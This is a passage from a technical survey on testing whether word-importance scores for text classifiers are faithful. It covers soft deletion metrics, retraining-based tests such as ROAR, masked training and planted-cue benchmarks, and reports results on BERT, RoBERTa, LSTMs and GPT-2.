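Ordinary deletion tests ignore the size of the scores. If two methods select the same top words, they get the same result, even if one scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) tries to use the sizes by deleting parts of words. Its method keeps a random selection of the numbers in each word's embedding and sets the rest to zero. With scores between 0 and 1, a word that scores 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test. The tests include every word, so there is no need to choose k.

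They then divide the drop in confidence by D, the drop when all embeddings are zero:

soft comprehensiveness = (drop after masking mainly high-scored words) / D

soft sufficiency = 1 − (drop after masking mainly low-scored words) / D

Negative drops count as zero. Higher is better for both, unlike for the original sufficiency.

Zhao and Aletras hope that text with partly masked words will be less unusual as input to the model than text with words missing. In tests on four datasets, their comprehensiveness measure had a diagnosticity of 0.529, compared with 0.394 for a normalized version of the ordinary measure. For sufficiency, the scores were 0.462 and 0.349.

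The improvement is clear, but the scores are still disappointing, since picking a winner at random would score 0.5. The scores for ordinary deletion are also far below those of Chan and colleagues, and the difference in datasets doesn't explain this. On SST and AG News, which both studies tested with BERT, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of about 0.41, compared with 0.75 in Chan and colleagues' study. The studies used mostly different scoring methods, and counting negative drops as zero may produce ties, but neither explanation has been tested. This result doesn't yet justify treating soft measures as more reliable.

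### Keeping the same share of every text

Huang and Chan found a flaw in a later version of the soft measures for models that generate text. In this version, a word's whole embedding either stays or becomes zero, and in the sufficiency test its score is the probability that it stays. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps most of the text, and the output changes little as a result. They measured this on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

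| Score | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers came second, although they contain no information about the model. Value zeroing, which scores a token by setting its representation inside the model to zero, came last and had kept only a tenth as many words. DeepLIFT is related to integrated gradients and compares activations with those for a reference input. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

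Their correction, called π-Soft, raises all scores of a text to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed share π. Suppose method A scores four words 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B scores them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but A keeps 50% of the words on average and B only 30%. For π = 0.3, the correction squares A's scores and leaves B's unchanged, so the two methods have the same scores and get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

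The correction has a limit. A score of exactly zero stays zero at any positive power, so a method that gives half of the words a zero can't keep more than half of the text unless the software first adds a small amount to each score. This matters for Grad-ELLM, which turns negative scores into zeros. For each token i in a layer, it computes

score = max(0, λ_i × Σ_c w_c v_ic)

where v_ic is entry c of the token's value vector and w_c is the gradient of the output logit with respect to the same entry of the attention layer's output. The factor λ_i takes the place of the attention weight. It is the score that normally goes into softmax, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which spreads the credit over more words. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

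The earlier results for gradient scores on Llama and Mistral came from this corrected test. The table compares gradient × input and random numbers with other methods, again averaged over five datasets, and higher is better throughout:

| Score | Keeping high-scored words, Llama | Keeping, Mistral | Removing high-scored words, Llama | Removing, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
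| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Random numbers | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

When the high-scored words stay, the five real methods in the table are within 0.02 of one another on each model, and random numbers now do clearly worse.

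Grad-ELLM has the highest average in the removal test on both models, but its lead is fragile. On Mistral it leads by only 0.003. On Llama its lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, where it scored 2.398. (Scores can exceed 1 because the altered text can change the output more than an all-zero input does.) Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), raw attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, using the same measures they then used to evaluate it.

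Huang and Chan repeated the tests with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text, so that removing a word couldn't change them. Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh of nine in the removal test on Llama. In an ordinary deletion test that counted label flips, value zeroing ranked first on Llama and raw attention ranked first on Mistral. Huang and Chan say value zeroing should in theory be unbeatable when such a test measures the change in probability, because it measures the effect of zeroing directly. The test is then circular again. Value zeroing is also slow, taking 45 seconds per review on Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for Grad-ELLM.

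Even with the correction, the methods beat random numbers only when the fixed share was above about half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or the methods rank the wrong words at the top. A third reason may be that zeroed embeddings create out-of-distribution inputs.

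## Retraining and masked training as fairer deletion tests

Deletion tests use out-of-distribution inputs, so confidence may drop because the text is full of gaps rather than because evidence was lost. Confidence may also stay high because the classifier happens to give strange texts the same label. The comparison with random rankings only partly solves this. For example, a score that favours verbs could break up sentences more than random deletion does, and would look faithful even if the classifier ignored verbs.

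### How classifiers respond to masked texts

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, give an example from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They ranked the words by integrated gradients and replaced them one after another with the placeholder for unknown words.

| Words replaced so far | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% |
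| "beautiful", "images" | 96.4% |
| "beautiful", "images", "solemn" | 71.7% |
| The same three and "The" | 86.0% |
| The same three, "The" and "and" | 94.8% |

Replacing "the" and "and" with placeholders raised the probability by 23 percentage points. The increase is more likely to come from how the classifier treats placeholders than from the words themselves, which are hardly evidence against a film. The ranking looks sensible, but a decision-flip measure gives it the worst possible result because the label never flipped.

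Crothers and colleagues then compared BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets. Their measure, fidelity, is 1 minus the usual decision-flip measure, so a text whose label never changes counts as 0. In each cell, BERT comes first and RoBERTa second:

| Dataset | F1 | Fidelity | Label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.910 / 0.920 | 0.491 / 0.455 | 35% / 36% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 0.903 / 0.907 | 0.304 / 0.118 | 9% / 86% |
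| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 0.836 / 0.830 | 0.103 / 0.050 | 88% / 94% |
| Tweets on climate change | 0.650 / 0.746 | 0.678 / 0.722 | 6% / 14% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa usually kept its label, which is arguably correct. BERT changed its label on 91% of the comments, so it must have labeled most of the harmless ones as toxic once enough words were missing. This mistake raises BERT's fidelity. Without the texts whose label never changed, fidelity is about 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.33 for BERT.

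An earlier study suggested, based on deletion measures, that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues reject using these measures to compare models, but still accept them for comparing different scores on the same model.

They also found that, on SST, replacing just two top-scored tokens moved a text's hidden representation far from those of ordinary texts. With about half of the tokens replaced in the Wikipedia comments, the average representation shifted by a cosine distance of 0.40 in BERT and 0.15 in RoBERTa. These shifts confirm that deletion tests rely on inputs the model wasn't trained to handle. They don't prove that the output is wrong, since a text with less information should have a different representation.

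### Remove and retrain

One repair is to train a new model on the altered texts, so that gaps are no longer unusual. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this for images and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

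1. Train a classifier and score the words of every text in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top-scored 10% of each text's tokens with mask tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20%, 30% and so on.
6. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens, and compare the two accuracy curves.

If the scores identify important words, accuracy should fall faster when the top-scoring words are removed than when random words are removed. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular scoring methods did no better than random on several large image datasets.

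Redundancy can produce this result even when the scores are faithful. Suppose every positive review contains both "gripping" and "moving", and no negative review contains either. A classifier needs only one of the words and may learn to rely on "gripping" alone. Faithful scores would then be 1 for "gripping" and 0 for "moving". After ROAR masks "gripping" everywhere, the new classifier learns to use "moving" instead, and accuracy stays at 100%. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a poor result can mean either unfaithful scores or redundant data.

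### Recursive ROAR

Madsen and colleagues solve this by computing new scores after each removal, a method they call Recursive ROAR. In the example, the second classifier relies on "moving", so a faithful score now ranks that word first. The next step masks it, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative and redundant with one another. With the weights of a linear model as scores, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible order of removal, while plain ROAR did not.

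But recursion helps only if the scores pick out at least one of the redundant words. If the classifier itself follows the either-word rule, leave-one-out scores both words zero, no higher than filler. Neither word is then more likely than "the" to be removed first, and the second gets a high score only after the first is removed.

Removing 10% of tokens at a time can also leave redundant words in place. On a task of predicting diabetes from hospital records, masking the 10% of tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients (about 51 tokens) lowered RoBERTa's F1 to 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time, and retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each, lowered it to 55%.

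To summarise the curves, Madsen and colleagues divide the area between the random curve and the score's curve by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. If accuracy averages 80% under random masking and 65% under masking by score, and is 50% with all tokens masked, the result is (80 − 65)/(80 − 50), or 50%. A value of 100% means performance drops immediately to its fully masked level, and zero or less means the scores do no better than random.

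They ran their tests on eight datasets with RoBERTa and the BiLSTMs that Jain and Wallace had used. The table shows the results for five of the datasets, with the BiLSTM before the slash and RoBERTa after it. The last, bAbI-3, is an artificial task whose questions require information from three sentences in a passage.

| Score | SST | IMDB | SNLI | Diabetes | bAbI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 16 / – | 30 / – | 37 / – | 67 / – | 78 / – |
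| Gradient norm | 8 / 26 | 3 / 25 | 19 / 51 | 57 / 58 | 73 / 34 |
| Gradient × input | 28 / 19 | 28 / 17 | −11 / 41 | 34 / 53 | 54 / 22 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 / 33 | 33 / 35 | −14 / 57 | 11 / 26 | 26 / −28 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated gradients ranks first on film reviews with both models but last on the diabetes task and bAbI-3. On SNLI, it is the best of the three methods for RoBERTa but worse than random for the BiLSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so users have to test the methods on their own combination. Integrated gradients also took about two-thirds of the total computing time, and Madsen and colleagues consider this rarely worthwhile.

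Attention weights had the highest value on five of the eight datasets, which seems to contradict Jain and Wallace. However, this result, like that of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler model, shows only that the highlighted words are useful to another model.

### What retraining measures

A new classifier can also learn from the pattern of masks. Madsen and colleagues compute the scores for the correct label, so the choice of masked words can reveal that label. In their example, "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. If a score marks "and" as important only in positive reviews, the test masks it in those and leaves it in negative ones. Any remaining "and" then identifies a review as negative, and accuracy can rise even though the texts contain fewer words. They saw such a rise on bAbI-3. They argue that this leak can make scores look less faithful than they are, but never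 more faithful.

A more basic objection is that the retrained classifier is a different model. ROAR measures how much information about the labels remains in the data, while a word importance score is meant to describe what one particular classifier did. A ranking of words by how strongly they correlate with the training labels could do very well in ROAR, even if it was made without running the classifier, because removing those words makes the task harder for any model. Conversely, suppose a classifier relies on a word that is useless for the task because of its random starting values. A faithful score would highlight that word, but masking it would not hurt a new classifier that doesn't rely on it.

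Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR can't evaluate a specific trained model. They say it evaluates a scoring method for a model architecture, and that the variation over five random seeds indicates what to expect from a single model. That is useful for choosing a method before training, but an auditor with one deployed classifier needs to know whether the scores are right for that classifier. Two of them, Madsen and Reddy, later listed this limitation as a disadvantage of retraining.

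Retraining also takes a lot of compute. With nine removal levels and five seeds, each scoring method needs 45 training runs per dataset. For images, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 runs. This was too many for ImageNet, a very large image dataset, so the comparison used a smaller one.

### Training the classifier on masked texts

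The alternative is to train the classifier to handle masked tokens before testing it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained a classifier to handle a fixed number of them. That suits explanations that name a fixed number of top words, but a full deletion curve runs from no masked tokens to all of them.

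In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) vary the number of tokens they mask during training. They leave half of the texts in each batch unmasked. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask about that share of the tokens at random. After training, they mask the top-scored 10% of tokens, compute new scores, mask another 10%, and so on. This is the Recursive ROAR procedure, but with the same classifier throughout.

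They trained two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and report no loss of performance on whole texts compared with ordinary training. The average excludes runs that failed to converge, which happened with the larger model on two artificial question-answering tasks. Training also needed roughly twice as many passes through the data.

The results for fully masked texts support the out-of-distribution objection. With ordinary training, RoBERTa did worse on these texts than a rule that always picks the most common label, even though its pretraining had included mask tokens. Masked training removed this problem.

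Training on randomly masked texts doesn't guarantee that the test texts will resemble those seen in training, because in the test the scores decide which words to mask. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore compared the hidden-layer values for the test texts with those for masked validation texts. The test texts passed this statistical check consistently only if the model had been trained with masking, and even then there were a few exceptions when every token was masked. The researchers stress that such a check can detect unusual inputs but can't prove there are none.

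The next table shows their results for the smaller RoBERTa on SST and on bAbI-2, an easier version of bAbI-3. Each number is the average gap, in percentage points, between performance under random masking and under masking by score. "Unsigned" means they dropped the minus signs before ranking the words.

| Score | SST, signed | SST, unsigned | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
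| Gradient norm | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |

The last row scores words with the beam search for the most damaging order of removal. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that leave-one-out and beam search are consistently the most faithful, which they expected because both use masks the classifier has learned to handle. They did not measure whether leave-one-out is less faithful after ordinary training, because they consider the test invalid for classifiers trained that way.

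Masked training makes the inputs less strange, but the test still favours these two methods because they resemble it. Much of the lead on SST also depends on the sign of the scores. Masking in order of signed score removes the words that support the correct label first and leaves those that oppose it, which can push the classifier to the wrong label. When signs are ignored, leave-one-out leads integrated gradients by only 2.9 points on SST and trails slightly on bAbI-2.

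The comparison may also disadvantage integrated gradients, because Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used all-zero embeddings as the reference input. Their classifier had learned to handle mask tokens, not zeros. Enguehard's results for DistilBERT suggest that a mask-token reference could make a large difference, but nobody has tried it in this setting.

The main limit of masked training is that it changes the classifier. In the reviews where "gripping" and "moving" always appear together, an ordinary classifier may rely on "gripping" alone. A classifier trained with masking often gets "moving" without "gripping", so it has to learn to use both. Masking "gripping" would strongly affect the first classifier and hardly affect the second. Testing the second therefore can't show whether a score is right for the first, even if both are equally accurate on whole texts.

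This matters less to someone who deploys a model trained with masking, because they are testing the same model they use. But they have to choose masked training before they train the model, and it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished classifier.

### Making training support part of the definition

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026 with Madsen among its authors, turns this idea into a requirement. Of its two conditions for faithfulness, the first, agreement, is

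|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the logit after an alteration, Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores alone, and ξ is the tolerance. The second, validity, is that training prepared the model for such alterations. A claim of faithfulness therefore has to name the alterations it covers.

The toy classifiers, which have no out-of-distribution inputs, show why validity alone is not enough. Let the predicted drop for several words be the sum of their scores:

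| Rule and words removed | Observed drop | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word rule: "gripping" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either-word rule: both words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negation rule: "not" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negation rule: both words | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Leave-one-out scores give the exact effect of deleting one of the two words, but not of deleting both. The reverse holds for integrated gradients computed from a reference input with every word absent. No amount of masked training would correct either error.

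The paper extends masked training from classifiers to the pretraining of a language model. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens at masking rates from 0% to 100%. To score an input token, the method replaces it with the mask and records the change in the logit. This is leave-one-out, though the paper gives it a different name.

The paper reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. It also compares smaller models over a thousandfold range of compute. Adding the interpretability module imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale, and measures of interpretability improved. These measures concern "concepts", which are human-recognisable topics that the module links to the model's internal values. One example is how accurately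 the model predicts the topics of a text. The measures do not show that word importance scores become more faithful in larger models.

A classifier built from a model that learned from masked text, such as Steerling-8B, may lose the model's ability to handle masks. RoBERTa also learned from masked text, but it failed on fully masked inputs after ordinary training as a classifier. Anyone who adapts Steerling-8B to classification would probably have to include masked texts in that training.

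### What each repair costs

| Test | Additional cost | Model that the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | None | The original classifier, on unusual inputs |
| ROAR | A training run for each scoring method, removal level and seed | New classifiers trained on the altered texts |
| Recursive ROAR | The same, plus new scores for all texts after each removal | New classifiers, and the later scores explain these too |
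| Masked training of a classifier | One training run with about twice as many passes through the data | The classifier with masked training |
| Masked training of a language model | Training a language model from the start | That language model, and perhaps classifiers built from it |

Once a classifier has had masked training, testing takes little compute. Testing the smaller RoBERTa on all 16 datasets took Madsen, Reddy and Chandar 38 minutes per seed on one graphics processor, not counting the time to compute the scores. Computing leave-one-out scores took 25 hours on IMDB, and beam search was too slow for the datasets with the longest texts.

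For a new classifier, masked training is the better choice because it takes far less computation than ROAR and the result applies to the model that people will use. For a classifier already in use, neither method tests the scores directly. An auditor can still run ordinary deletion tests, but should check how the classifier labels heavily masked texts before interpreting any drop in confidence.

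## Testing scores on models with a planted cue

Researchers cannot look up which words a trained classifier relied on, but they can train one to rely on a cue they chose. They insert the cue into some of the training texts, assign labels according to it, confirm that the model follows it, and check whether a scoring method ranks it at the top. This test deletes no words, so it avoids the main problem with deletion tests.

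### Inserting the cue and checking that the model follows it

The best-known protocol for text comes from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, and works as follows:

1. Choose a type of cue.
2. Insert it into copies of real texts, give each copy the label that the cue dictates, and add the copies to the training data. Make a test set in which every text contains the cue.
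3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Verify that the first model follows the cue.
5. Score the words of the test texts with each method.
6. Count how often the top-ranked tokens are the cue.

They built three types of cue from new tokens that never occur in the original data. Written here as #0 and #1, these work as follows:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
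- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The two-token cues imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", which models trained on film reviews are known to exploit. Neither a "3" alone nor the same words in another order would indicate much about a review's sentiment. Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the model would be less likely to treat texts with a two-token cue as a different kind of input.

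The text around the cue is drawn at random, so a scathing review can carry the label "positive". This makes step 4 quite convincing. Models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the cue texts correctly, which shows that they learned the cue. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three cues.

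### Scoring a method

The main measure, precision, is the share of the cue's k tokens that appear among the top k tokens of the ranking. Mean rank measures how far down the ranking one has to go to find the whole cue.

Suppose 100 texts each have 20 words, including a one-word cue. A method ranks the cue first in 80 texts, second in 10 and eleventh in the other 10.

| Measure | Method | Random ranking |
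|---|---|---|
| Texts with the cue ranked first | 80 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Mean rank of the cue | 2.1 | 10.5 |

A random ranking puts the cue first in one text out of 20, so the method puts it first 16 times as often as chance. With 100 texts, the sampling error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so another method with 85 hits is not clearly better. The chance rate depends on the length of the texts and the cue. It is 0.005 for a one-word cue in a 200-word review and 0.10 for a two-word cue in a 20-word sentence.

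The table doesn't include the same method's result on a model that never learned the cue, which would be a useful control. If the method also ranks the special token first in 60 of 100 texts on that model, it probably tends to score unusual tokens highly, and the 80 hits are much less impressive. The protocol trains such a model, but uses it only to check accuracy.

### Results for BERT and LSTMs

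Bastings and colleagues used SST, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets, with BERT before the slash and the LSTM after it. Integrated gradients explain the logit here, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies in which the token for unknown words replaces removed words.

| Score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
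|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.53 |
| Gradient, average of its entries | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.78 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 0.76 |
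| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.20 / 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

The gradient norm is nearly perfect for BERT but mediocre for the LSTM. Gradient × input is perfect for the LSTM's single-token cue but finds the same cue in fewer than half of BERT's texts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. For a two-token cue, a precision of 0.5 often means that the method finds only one of the tokens. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader had to go through an average of 26 tokens in the LSTM's gradient-norm ranking to find both parts of the token-in-context cue, but only two in BERT's, the fewest possible.

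LIME is the most consistent method in the table when it has enough copies. With only 100 copies, Interpreto's default, its precision for the ordered pair on IMDB fell from 0.71 to 0.44 for BERT. Using the mask token instead of the unknown-word token also made LIME worse in several settings.

Integrated gradients did badly on BERT when the reference input was all-zero embeddings, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text. Its precision was the same as that of gradient × input in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, so averaging over 100 or 1,000 points on the path did not improve precision.

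These figures come from one training run per model. Differences of a few hundredths could disappear with another random seed, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.43 is unlikely to.

### Why small settings changed the ranking

BERT's design may explain why the gradient norm is almost perfect on it while the average of the gradient's entries is poor. Before its first layer, BERT takes each position's vector, subtracts the average of its entries, and divides the result by their spread. Adding the same amount to every entry of an embedding therefore can't change the output. The slope in that direction is the sum of the gradient's entries, so this sum has to be zero for every word. A gradient of (5, −5), for example, has a norm of about 7.1 and an average of 0. Ranking BERT's words by the average therefore means ranking them by rounding errors. These tend to be larger where the gradient is larger,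 which may be why the precision was still well above chance.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the average in their own planted-cue test and found a single-token cue in only 12% to 13% of SST sentences. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging.

The same step in BERT probably hurts gradient × input and integrated gradients from zeros. Both depend on how the model's output changes when an embedding shrinks, and dividing by the spread undoes much of the shrinking. Moving the embedding towards the mask token's embedding instead changes its direction, which the step doesn't undo.

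Explaining the probability instead of the logit made little difference to the plain gradient scores but lowered the precision of integrated gradients. With the mask token as the reference, BERT's mean precision for the single-token cue fell from 0.80 to 0.52. Switching to the probability multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which is the same for every word at a given point and so doesn't change the ranking of plain gradient scores. Integrated gradients averages over a path along which this factor varies, so it gives most weight to the stretch where p is near 0.5, which may be far from the real text.

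### Leaving the cue as the only information

A planted cue doesn't guarantee a known correct explanation if the rest of the input also predicts the label. In one earlier image test, dogs and birds appeared on different kinds of background, and the researchers assumed that a correct explanation had to highlight the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model could do well with the animal alone or the background alone, so a correct explanation didn't necessarily have to highlight the background.

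They solve this by weakening the original evidence before planting the cue. When there are two possible labels, each example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. No model that ignores the cue can then have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a model that reaches 97% on 1,000 test texts must be using the cue. In the examples that Bastings and colleagues add, the cue alone determines the label, which has much the same effect.

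For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a BiLSTM with one attention layer, much like the models that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, and it classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Only the articles were informative about the label, but they received 8.6% of the attention. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so spreading the attention evenly would have given them almost as much.

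They also split each review in half and made the articles match the label in only one half. In the other half, the articles were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6%. When the informative articles were in the first half, their average share was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. One of these models attended almost only to the informative articles, but models retrained on the same data usually did not.

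As with "waste" and "was", the BiLSTM may have copied the evidence into neighbouring hidden vectors. Attending to "beer" could then be an effective way to use the article before it, but it still highlights the wrong word.

Rationale models, which have one component that selects words and another that classifies the text from those words alone, did better. In the simple setup, nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. With the split reviews, they still selected almost only articles, but these included useless ones. The classifier could therefore have used any of the selected words, but it did not necessarily use them all.

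### Networks built by hand

Training leaves some doubt about what a model has learned. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this by setting the weights of four small LSTMs by hand to solve simple tasks on strings of symbols. One checks whether a string contains more a's than b's, and one predicts the next closing bracket. The other two check whether a string contains a before b, b before c, c before d, or d before c, with or without other symbols in between. They give the same answers, but one keeps counts and the other imitates an automaton, a machine whose only memory is its current state.

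Hao compared five methods by removing the highest-scored symbol, recomputing the scores and repeating this until none of the four pairs remained. Any string of these symbols is a valid input, so this deletion test has no out-of-distribution problem. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, and lower is better:

| Score | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (zeros) | 61.8 | 52.6 |
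| Gradient, sum of its entries | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients come close to the best possible order on one network and are hardly better than random on the other, even though both networks classify every string the same way. On the automaton network, gradient × input and relevance propagation give the last symbol all the credit for the predicted label.

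Summing the gradient's entries fails here for much the same reason that averaging them fails on BERT. In the network that compares a's with b's, the entries for "a" and "b" are equal and opposite, so every symbol scores zero.

In the bracket network, saturation reduced all the gradient scores, including integrated gradients, to zero for every bracket, while relevance propagation did highlight the matching one. But Hao fixed the network's internal switches at extreme values, which probably makes saturation much worse than in trained networks. He also varied these values in the network that compares a's with b's. Relevance propagation left the start of the string blank, wherever it held equally many a's and b's, on 22% of test strings at one setting and 99.8% at another. The network's accuracy was 100% in both cases.

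Even when we know exactly how a network works, we can disagree about which inputs are important. Given the string "aacb", the network outputs yes because an a precedes the b. Leave-one-out gives both a's a score of zero, because removing either one still leaves an a before the b. Hao counts this as a failure because both a's belong to a matching pair. Someone who asks which symbols the answer depends on would call the zeros correct, as with "gripping" and "moving".

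### When the model uses the cue only partly

Few natural cues are as decisive as the one Bastings and colleagues planted. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied weaker ones. They inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a name, adding the "negative" name to positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. When 1% contained a name, the model always followed the name if it contradicted the review. When 0.1% contained a name and the name matched its usual label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by an average of 4 points.

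There is no obvious right score for a name that changes some predictions but not others. The score should probably rise with the model's reliance on the name, and *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found such a trend, with the SHAP scores of planted words shrinking as the link between word and label weakened. But a trend over many texts can't show whether the score is right in any one of them.

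Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether scores could separate the planted name from a random name in the same reviews. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution, did this better than integrated gradients. Their method multiplies the attention a token receives by how far its vector pushes the output towards one label, much like the product of weight and value in a single attention layer. It needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. However, they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these planted names, so the test favours it. They warn that with other cues it could highlight a full stop whose vector has merely collected information from the sentence.

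GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and planted-cue tests of word scores on large language models seem to be rare. A typical recent evaluation, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), covers models with up to 32 billion parameters but tests its word scores by setting embeddings to zero. *LLM Forensics* (2026) plants a trigger phrase that makes models of up to 8 billion parameters continue in French, but it scores internal features instead of words. In late layers, a feature could score high because it helps produce French text, even though changing it didn't control the trigger's effect. The paper therefore treats gradient scores only as supporting evidence, alongside direct interventions on the features.

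### Natural cues and unknown ones

Unlike ordinary evidence, a planted token also always supports the predicted label, so a score loses little by having no sign. In a real review, praise and criticism push the prediction in opposite directions, and the gradient norm can't tell them apart. This difference affects which method does best, and it may be one reason integrated gradients did better than the gradient norm on film reviews in Madsen and colleagues' retraining tests of RoBERTa.

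Natural cues could provide a more realistic test, if researchers knew which ones a model uses. As with the giveaway words in SNLI, a correlation in the data doesn't show that a model uses a cue. In MNLI, another natural language inference dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but a classifier may not rely on the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose such patterns and keeps those that reliably correlate with a label. It then uses a language model to edit each pattern out of real examples while preserving their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's probability for that label falls. Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. On sentiment classification, none of the patterns passed. *UNMASK* doesn't test word scores, but the patterns it confirms could serve as cues in such a test, though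 the results would depend on the quality of the edits.

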